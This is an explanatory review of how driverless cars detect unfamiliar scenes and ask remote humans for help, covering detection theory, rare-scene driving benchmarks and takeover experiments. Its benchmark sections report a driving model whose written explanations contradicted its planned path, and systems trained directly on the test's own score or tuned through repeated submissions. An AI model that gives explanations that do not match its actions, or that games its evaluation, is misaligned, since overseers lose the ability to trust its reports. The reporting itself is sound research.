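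Research on the method continues. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on dividing the load between experts and on data that change over time. The original method can learn that people read hand signals well if it has records of them doing so, but no such records exist for a new kind of scene.

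### Noise and lack of knowledge

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In an ambiguous case, the available information fits more than one label, as when glare hides a signal lamp. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers often call the uncertainty in ambiguous cases aleatoric (from noise in the scene) and the uncertainty in novel cases epistemic (from lack of knowledge). More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but can't recover a lamp that the camera failed to capture.

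The distinction affects what the car should do. A remote worker who sees the same glare has little advantage over the software, so the car may do better to wait for another frame or use another sensor. But a person may recognise an overturned trailer that was missing from the network's training data.

A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish a scene that is unclear to every network from one on which the networks disagree. Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that a signal is lit. In one scene, both give 50%. In another, one gives 99% and the other gives 1%. The average is 50% in both scenes, but both networks are uncertain about the first, while they are confident in opposite answers about the second.

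Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, quantifies the difference. The networks' average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both scenes. Each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit in the unclear scene, but only 0.08 bits in the scene where the networks contradict each other. Subtracting the individual entropy from the entropy of the average measures how much the networks disagree, which is 0 bits in the unclear scene and 0.92 bits in the other.

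### Ways to detect an unfamiliar input

An ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it was trained on. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows one such model labelling an armchair in the road as "road". Researchers call an input from outside the training distribution "out-of-distribution". They detect such inputs by scoring how strange each one is and flagging any that score above a threshold.

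The easiest score to compute is the classifier's own lack of confidence. It suits ambiguous cases, but ordinary training doesn't force confidence to be low on a strange object. Developers can also train an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting points, and measure how much they disagree. The networks may give different answers where the training data don't determine one. But they all learned from the same examples, so they may share a false cue, such as treating anything yellow as a sign.

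Another score is the distance from the current input to the nearest training cases, usually measured between the network's internal features rather than raw images. The score can reflect only differences that those features retain. If a network has learned to find signs and people, its features may not encode whether a sign's pole is fixed in the ground.

Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. The developer sets aside some familiar cases, say 999, and records their scores. A new case brings the total to 1,000. If it is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking (ignoring ties), so an alarm triggered by any score among the ten highest will go off for 1% of familiar cases. The same reasoning can produce a set of labels that contains the right one at least 99% of the time, and a car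 could ask for help whenever the set contains both "lit" and "unlit".

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so in a blackout the label sets may contain the right answer far less than 99% of the time. The alarm still goes off on 1% of familiar scenes, but the theory sets no minimum on how many unfamiliar ones it catches. Successive video frames break the assumption even without a shift, because each frame depends on the one before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites one attempt to extend conformal detection to such data.

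### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network can become more confident as inputs get further from its training data. A ReLU network is built largely from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. These units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in any given direction.

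If we multiply all of an input's values by an ever larger number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each label's score changes at a constant rate, and one label almost always pulls ahead. With two labels, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a lead of 4 gives 98%, and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%. The confidence approaches 100% however little the input resembles the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, and a rule that rejects low-confidence cases doesn't catch these inputs, since their confidence is high.

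The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which they scaled up random noise until the networks were confident, then forced the values back into the valid range for images. Across four sets of training images, the networks gave 98.7% to 99.9% of these noise images a confidence above 95%.

A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on new images of the same kind and 80% on photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers. After Hein and colleagues trained a network to have low confidence on noise, it accepted only 12% of the house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But the share accepted stayed at 71% for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs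 that look much more like the training images. The unfamiliar scenes a car meets probably resemble its training data more closely than house numbers resemble animals and vehicles.

Changing the network can stop it from being overconfident about inputs extremely far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that receives most of the confidence when inputs are far from that data. This helps less with a strange scene made of ordinary-looking parts.

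### When detection is impossible to learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

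They proved that this is impossible for any family of practical interest if the pairs are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar cases may then overlap. The dark crossroads is an example. An image of a flashing signal taken between flashes may be identical to one taken during a power cut, and no detector can tell the two situations apart from that image alone.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar conditions don't overlap, it can be impossible to learn to tell them apart. For example, a detector trained on dry and flooded roads may encounter a damp one. Damp roads may be a familiar condition that the training sample happened to miss, or they may be new. The training data would be the same in both cases, so the algorithm must classify damp roads the same way in both and will be wrong in one.

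For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are far too many possible images for any fleet to sample. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reached similar negative results for AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing a better one would not solve the problem.

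Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but identified conditions that are sufficient. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. With enough examples, its errors become rare. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties like this one. Fang and colleagues found detection learnable for images that differ clearly in both content and style, and advised against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

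Whether the theory implies a problem for cars depends on how much road scenes differ from one another. A motorway lane with an armchair in it differs greatly from an empty lane by almost any measure. But the worker holding a stop sign in Koopman's example is similar to the ordinary signs in the training data, even though the car has to respond differently.

### Missed cases and needless questions

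Any threshold for asking for help trades missed cases against needless questions. As an invented example, suppose a fleet meets 100,000 scenes and would make a serious error in 100 of them if it never asked. Suppose also that each error counts as a loss of 1,000, each question counts as a loss of 1, and every answer is prompt and correct.

| How readily the cars ask | Errors missed | Needless questions | All questions | Total cost |
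| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very readily | 1 | 20,000 | 20,099 | 21,099 |
| Readily | 5 | 2,000 | 2,095 | 7,095 |
| Reluctantly | 20 | 200 | 280 | 20,280 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

Asking readily has the lowest total cost here, even though more than 95% of the questions are unnecessary. If each question costs 10, that total rises to 25,950, and asking reluctantly becomes the better policy at 22,800. A company whose staff are overloaded may therefore have good reason to make its cars ask less often and accept more errors. Only a better detector can reduce both columns at once.

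A car can also wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm, which reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the start of an unfamiliar scene as a change in the car's errors in predicting where other road users will go. A standard test for such a change keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. If the errors are independent, false alarms are at least e^h frames apart on average, while the delay in detecting a real change grows roughly in proportion to h.

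Suppose the car checks ten frames a second and each unfamiliar frame adds 0.5 to the total on average. A threshold of 5 detects the change in about one second but guarantees only 15 seconds between false alarms. A threshold of 10 takes about two seconds and guarantees 37 minutes. At 34 mph, the car travels about 15 metres in the extra second.

### How well recent detectors work

Li and colleagues tested detectors on a benchmark of lidar recordings that includes both natural hazards and objects placed in the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. Some classes, such as road and building, supply most of the points, so their own method adjusts the strangeness score to compensate. It also trains on artificial hazards, made by raising patches of the road surface into irregular bumps.

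| Result on the hidden test set | Highest raw score (MaxLogit) | Ensemble | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary points flagged when the detector catches 95% of hazard points | 81.49% | 58.05% | 3.30% |
| AUC | 84.53% | 86.74% | 99.26% |
| Average precision | 0.95% | 5.17% | 61.31% |
| Recall of whole objects | 26.14% | 16.75% | 25.58% |

Average precision measures the share of flagged points that belong to hazards, averaged over different thresholds. The ensemble has an average precision of only 5%, despite an AUC of 87%, because hazard points are so rare. If a scan contains 100,000 ordinary points, the ensemble flags about 58,000 of them at the 95% setting, and the new method flags 3,300. That is still many points, so the software groups neighbouring ones into objects before scoring whole hazards.

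When scored on whole objects, the new method recovered about a quarter of the hazards in the hidden test set, slightly fewer than the crude raw score did. Most of its gain came from raising far fewer false alarms. An object counts as recovered only if the predicted shape overlaps the real one well enough, so a car might still brake for a hazard that was counted as missed because its outline was poor. On the validation recordings, the new method had recovered 50.5% of the objects, about twice the share.

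## Tests of driving software on rare and unseen scenes

A car that detects an armchair in the road still has to drive round it, stop or ask for help. Researchers have two main ways to test what the software does next. In an open-loop test, the software plans a path for a recorded scene, and a scoring program compares the plan with the path a human drove or with paths that human raters approved. The recording stays the same whatever the software plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planned path and gives the software the new view, so a small error can grow into a crash. Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving, but producing realistic camera images for them takes a lot of computing.

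### Roundabouts in a simulator

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues trained planners in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, then tested them on oddly angled turns, hills and roundabouts, which were not in the training. They called this closed-loop benchmark CARNOVEL.

Their own planner, RIP, uses an ensemble of networks. Each network rates how likely an expert would be to follow a candidate path, and one version of RIP picks the path whose lowest rating is highest. In an invented example, two networks rate a swerve at 9 and 3, and a gentle slowdown at 6 and 5. The swerve has the higher average, but this version picks the slowdown because its lowest rating is 5, while the swerve's is 3.

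| Planner | Odd turns completed | Hills completed | Roundabouts completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning by Cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 74.3% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, average rating | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38% |
| RIP, lowest rating | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42% |

Learning by Cheating and the Deep Imitative Model both completed almost every trip in a second simulated town with familiar kinds of roads.

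Filos and colleagues also used CARNOVEL to test whether a planner's uncertainty could predict a crash. For each planner, they took 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement within the RIP ensemble was a useful predictor, but the Deep Imitative Model's single estimate was not. A variant called AdaRIP queried an expert whenever the disagreement passed a threshold and learned from the answer. Its success rate rose as it received more answers.

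The "expert" was CARLA's autopilot, the same program that had supplied the training examples, and it responded immediately. A remote human operator might need more than four seconds. After enough answers, the roundabouts were no longer new to the driving software, so the later trials measured learning more than the handling of new scenes.

### Cones, wrecks and lane changes

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) compared hand-written and learned planners on interPlan, a closed-loop benchmark of 80 rare scenarios. They started from ordinary recorded traffic and added cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars or pedestrians stepping out near a bus stop. Other scenarios required lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. None of the planners had trained on the altered scenes. Each received the positions of the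 objects directly, so perception errors could not affect the results.

The best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 out of 100 on common scenes but 42 on the rare scenes in interPlan, where the two best learned planners each scored 25. At accident sites, seven of the eight planners scored 0 and the other scored 18. A planner there has to work out that two cars with overlapping outlines have collided and will not drive away, but driving data hardly ever include such cars.

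PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet it scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios because it drove smoothly and hit nothing. A car that got stuck in front of an obstacle scored 0, the same as one that caused a collision, so a driverless car that stopped in front of a wreck and called for help would also have scored 0.

Hallgarten and colleagues also gave a language model a written description of each scene. Once a second, the model chose a behaviour such as merging left or waiting, and PDM-Closed worked out the path. This hybrid scored 53 with the small model Llama-7B and 48 with a larger Llama. With GPT-3.5 it scored 40, which was worse than PDM-Closed alone. One scenario is worth at most 1.25 points, so the gap between the two Llama models amounts to about four scenarios. The hybrid often switched between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck, and the language model's choices often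 contradicted its analysis of the scene.

The researchers built scenes by hand because low scores are a poor way to find rare scenes. Of the 51 ordinary test scenes on which PDM-Closed scored below 60, 28 did so because of simulator faults or unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic. Another 13 did so because of basic planner errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

### Waymo's rare scenes

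Many developers have moved to end-to-end models. Some of these models are built on vision-language models, which handle both images and text, and some write out their reasoning before they plan. Waymo searched its own driving logs for real rare scenes, such as construction zones during marathons and pedestrians falling off scooters (Waymo, 2025).

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare driving scenes. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic search rules kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers then discarded about 70% of those, leaving 0.03%, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Such scenes are much more common than the once-in-a-million-miles surprises in Koopman's calculation.

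The scenes fall into eleven categories, including construction, debris, cut-ins and special vehicles. The rules used to search for scenes cover uniformed people directing traffic, road closures and emergency vehicles that block the road. Most of these rules depend on labels from Waymo's existing software, so they mainly find kinds of scene that someone has already thought to describe. Reviewers also picked some scenes by hand.

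WOD-E2E is an open-loop test. Human raters score three possible paths for the next five seconds, starting from 10 points. They take off 2 for an unsafe, illegal or late move and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The model's path earns a rated path's full score if it stays close enough to it at three and five seconds. Outside that tolerance, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

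Here r is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the tolerance, calculated separately for sideways and lengthways distance, with the larger value used. At three seconds and normal speeds, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre, so a model 1.2 metres to one side of a path rated 9 scores 9 × 0.1^0.2, or 5.7. The scoring program uses the rated path that gives the most points, averages the results for the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

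A model that turns right when every rated path turns left still gets the minimum score of 4, so an average of 8 could mean 8 in every scene, or 10 in two thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest. In the comparison in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026), the system that most often stayed within the accepted distance of the reference driving did so in only 70.7% of cases.

### Scores since 2025

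| System | Score on the hidden test | Relevant training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-Trajectory, 2025 | 7.543 | Small network with no language model |
| AutoVLA, 2025 | 7.556 | Rewarded for staying near the recorded path |
| HMVLM, 2025 | 7.736 | No reinforcement learning |
| NativeDrive, 2026 | 7.86 | No reinforcement learning |
| Poutine, 2025 | 7.986 | Rewarded with the test's own score |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with a controller, 2026 | 8.135 | Controller trained on 120 validation scenes |

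AutoVLA, HMVLM and Poutine all use language models that reason before planning, but their scores differ by more than 0.4. Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's own attempts a score, called a reward, and strengthens the choices that score well. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward, which was the same measure the test used.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the highest score and lists the next best, DriveMA-4B, at 8.079. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and text into a driving path. The paper's system combines NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a small controller that adjusts how strongly the model's reasoning guides its path. It scored 0.149 higher than Poutine, a gain of about 2.5% of the range from 4 to 10. It is hard to tell how much further scores could rise, because the maximum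 depends on the best-rated path in each scene, which may be rated below 10.

### Alpamayo and its explanations

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced an earlier model in this family. The model writes a short explanation linking something visible in the scene to a driving decision, then plans the path. NVIDIA drew on 80,000 hours of driving and added explanations to 700,000 video clips. The test scenes came from areas that NVIDIA had kept out of the training data.

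The open-loop test measured the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the model's six suggested paths over about six seconds. On ordinary scenes, adding explanations reduced this distance from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, or about 5%. On difficult scenes, it fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. The closest path can only be identified by comparing all six with the recorded one, but a car on the road must choose a path without that comparison.

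NVIDIA also ran 75 difficult closed-loop scenes of 20 seconds each. The share in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%, or from about 13 scenes to 8. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a change within the margin of error. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA left out events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable beyond that distance. A detour round a crash site could easily take a car further than that.

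A separate experiment tested whether the explanations matched the driving. When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, the average grade another AI model gave them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the rate of agreement between explanation and planned path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that rate to 0.85. Before this training, one model correctly explained that the car should stop at a stop sign and then set off again, but it planned a path that stopped halfway and never resumed. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the path is safe, and a poor basis for deciding whether to ask for help.

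### High scores on one test and low scores on another

NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, tests plans on short real recordings in which the other traffic does not react. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reports a score of 94.66 on NAVSIM's first version. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human reference score as 94.8.

The two totals are nearly equal, but the human drivers scored higher for avoiding collisions, with 100 against the model's 99.21. The model made up most of the gap by covering more ground, scoring 92.33 for progress against the humans' 87.5. According to Xu and colleagues, NAVSIM consists mostly of ordinary scenes, so a score close to the human one is little evidence of how well the model handles rare scenes.

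Closed-loop results are much less impressive. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) reports 94.2 on NAVSIM for its planner, but only 22.7 on the hard scenes of HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, and 39.2 on the extreme ones. The two benchmarks measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The HUGSIM scores were still clearly better than the 18.8 and 32.5 of an earlier planner with the same underlying network. On Bench2Drive, another closed-loop test, the planner in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* completed 31.36% of the 220 routes, the best result among the systems in that paper's comparison.

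*DrivingBench* (2026) tests general-purpose vision-language models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla along a 127-metre course. On its first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way. Progress counts only while the car is within 4 metres of the centre line. With a 3-metre limit, the same attempt would score 17%, because the car swung as much as 5.4 metres wide before recovering. A short course doesn't represent city traffic well, but the test distinguishes being able to drive through a scene from only being able to describe it.

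### Hand signals, roadworks and emergency scenes

Driverless cars have misread hand signals and closed lanes on public roads, but overall benchmark scores are a weak measure of how well a model handles either. WOD-E2E's overall score is the average of its scores in eleven categories, and scenes with people directing traffic fall under construction. If a model's construction score dropped by a full point, its overall score would drop by only 0.09. That is more than the 0.056 gap between the two leading systems, but a model could still rank first while being worse than its rival at following a flagger if it did better in other categories.

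Software can score highly on tests limited to gestures. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 8 metres. The test used a fixed set of standard gestures under controlled conditions, so it is unclear how well the network would cope with smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer. The paper also cites research in which vision-language models struggled to interpret pedestrians' moving gestures. An independent review found that certain commercial robotaxis can respond to traffic police, but outsiders rely on public tests to compare one system with another.

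Besides recognising the gesture, the car has to judge whether the person has authority over traffic and whether the instruction overrides a red light. Tandon and colleagues recommend passing the uncertainty about both the gesture and the person's authority to the planner.

For roadworks, interPlan scored planning separately from perception. PDM-Closed scored 18 at construction sites and the hybrid with GPT-3.5 scored 52, but the hybrid scored 0 at accident sites. Ten scenarios of each kind are too few to establish a general advantage, but the results suggest that a planner that can handle one kind of blocked lane may not handle another.

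### Credit for asking

CARNOVEL measured whether the model's uncertainty rose before a crash, and AdaRIP used that signal to request help. The scores from WOD-E2E, NAVSIM and NVIDIA's simulator do not reward requests for help. On NAVSIM, a car that stopped to wait for an answer would get a lower score for progress. A developer who trains a model to maximise such a score therefore has no reason to teach it to ask for help.

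*Language2Drive* (2026) tests the step after a car requests help, when it receives an instruction. It gives a model the same Waymo scene twice with different instructions, such as to stop or to go, and checks whether the path changes accordingly. The final set has 241 such pairs. In remote assistance, the car would also have to reject bad advice, so following every instruction would not be enough.

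A small change to the existing tests could also measure how well a model recognises when it needs help. Each model could submit a confidence rating with its path, and the organisers could recalculate its average score without the 5% or 10% of scenes on which it was least confident. If the average rose sharply, the model would have identified its own worst scenes. Two models with the same original average could have very different recalculated averages, and the one that identified its failures would be safer to use with a remote worker.

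### Whether a published list stays novel

Reasoning models may be closing the performance gap between common and rare scenes. Explanations improved Alpamayo-R1 more than twice as much on difficult scenes as on ordinary ones, which fits the idea that general knowledge helps where driving data are scarce. Alpamayo 1.5 reached the top of the WOD-E2E results even though it was trained with different cameras and a different vehicle, and its main networks stayed fixed while the controller was trained.

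That controller, however, learned from 120 scenes that Waymo had published with human ratings. *HERMES* (2026) adds detailed labels to Waymo's published training and validation recordings, and *NativeDrive* (2026) trains on Waymo's scenes along with two other datasets. The hidden test scenes are new recordings, but Waymo selected them with the same search rules as the 2,037 training scenes. A scene with workers directing traffic is no longer novel to a model that has trained on many similar recordings.

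Training on rare scenes may not help much by itself. In a trial by Xu and colleagues, a simple model scored 7.14 before training on them and 7.22 afterwards. Adding more cameras and repeatedly sampling possible paths raised the score to 7.39, so the new scenes accounted for about a third of the gain. Training directly on the score, through reinforcement learning, seems to matter more. The best 2026 result that *NativeDrive* lists without reinforcement learning is 7.86, which is below the 2025 score of Poutine, a system that used it. The systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

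Developers also reuse the same test. Waymo's *Challenges* page says the company is holding no formal competition in 2026 but its leaderboards remain open. Even though the answers are hidden, developers who submit repeatedly can keep whichever changes happen to raise their scores on those 1,505 scenes.

The gains on WOD-E2E are small but probably real for the kinds of scene on Waymo's list, and they are useful, since a car that copes better with fallen scooters is safer. But they are weak evidence about kinds of scene that nobody has listed. In CARLA, for example, planners that had nearly perfect scores in a second town failed at most of the roundabouts.

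A new set of scenes would help to distinguish generalisation from familiarity with the test. Waymo could record the scenes after the leading models had finished training and choose them differently, such as by collecting every case in which a remote worker had to help. If the models did about as well on those scenes as on equally difficult ones from the old test, the case for general reasoning would be much stronger. The organisers could begin by publishing separate scores for the cities that appear only in the WOD-E2E test set, although a new city does not guarantee new kinds of event.

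## Experiments with people who take over or advise

A car that asks for help in time still depends on how fast a person responds and how often that person is right. Designers need both numbers to decide when the car should ask, and they have to get them from experiments with people.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people often do badly in this role, focusing on control rooms in the process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which can be an odd assortment and usually includes dealing with anything abnormal.

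Operators' physical skills also deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Someone who has spent years watching the automation may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

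People need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once works from minimal information. Constant monitoring doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

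Her remedy depended on the speed of the failure. The machine should shut the process down itself if that is simple and cheap. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A driverless taxi can usually wait for a slow human answer when it is stopped at a line, but not when it is heading towards a wreck at 75 mph.

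In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. Poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

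Endsley and Kaber followed this up in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared several ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer, with 30 participants. Performance improved when the computer was working and carried out the decisions. When the computer failed, people who had not helped carry out the decisions recovered less well.

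### Five or seven seconds of warning

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) measured how drivers cope with a sudden takeover request. They put 32 BMW employees in a motion simulator, on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h (75 mph). The drivers had been told that the automation was flawless and needed no watching, and they did a distracting visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved away, revealing a crash in their lane, while the middle lane was free. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crash, and half had 7.

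A comparison group drove the same route by hand and heard no warning sound. After exclusions, the results covered 28 drivers with automation and only 13 without it.

| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
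| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with more warning reacted later but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The simulated blind spot was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car there could have led to a collision. Three drivers in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

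Peak acceleration shows how violent the manoeuvre was. It was two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving, even with 7 seconds of warning. The difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant on this measure. The experiment therefore supports the claim that automation makes the response rougher more strongly than the claim that two extra seconds of warning make it smoother.

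### Looking without understanding

Gold and colleagues counted an action as deliberate when the driver turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. Researchers still commonly use these thresholds. They mark when the driver starts driving, but a driver can reach them while still unsure what is ahead.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites findings that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one scenario to another, perhaps because these movements are close to a reflex. The time they need to act deliberately varies more. In one experiment, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because there was more to take in.

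Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators. One is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre. A longer time looks safer, but a driver can achieve it by braking so hard that it frightens the people on board.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes the clearest case of looking without understanding, found in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The automation was highly reliable, but the drivers had to supervise it, as in a Level 2 car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

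Of 76 drivers who faced this test, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. They crashed even though reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Given the sample size, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, compared ratings of trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who did not. Only drivers with high trust crashed, and some of them never put their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. A camera that checks where a driver is looking can't detect that expectation.

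The test-track drivers received no takeover request to alert them that the car needed help, so the result applies to mistakes that the software doesn't detect. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was also responsible for catching such mistakes.

### Averages and slow drivers

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why the times varied, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

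| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s* |

*Five or fewer experiments.

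Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Drivers given a long warning take longer partly because they choose to. The slowest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those under pressure. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate how fast people can take over from how fast they choose to.

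Average takeover times give little information about the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers. The distribution of takeover times also has a longer tail on the slow side.

In Gold's 7-second group, drivers first steered after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of such drivers would take more than 7 seconds to begin steering, and about 0.1%, or a thousand in a million, would take more than 10. Many of them would have braked by then, and the estimate is rough because 13 drivers are far too few to establish the shape of the tail.

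### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in January 2021, sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. According to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and a later one allows 130 km/h and lane changes.

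After a takeover request, the regulation gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the system starts to stop the car, unless there is a severe fault. During that time, the system keeps driving and has to handle whatever happens. If the driver responds too slowly, the car should stop. In Gold's simulator, by contrast, the driver had to avoid the wreck without help.

A 10-second warning is longer than most experiments suggest is necessary. Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. In those that measured takeover time, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended warning left them another 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65. An earlier review of 17 studies also judged 10 seconds adequate. But one experiment that tested warnings of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds recommended 15, and in another, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds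 to 15.

To give a long warning, the car has to recognise the problem from far away. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. The end of a mapped section is easy to predict at that distance, but a fallen tree is not, so the car has to deal with the tree on its own.

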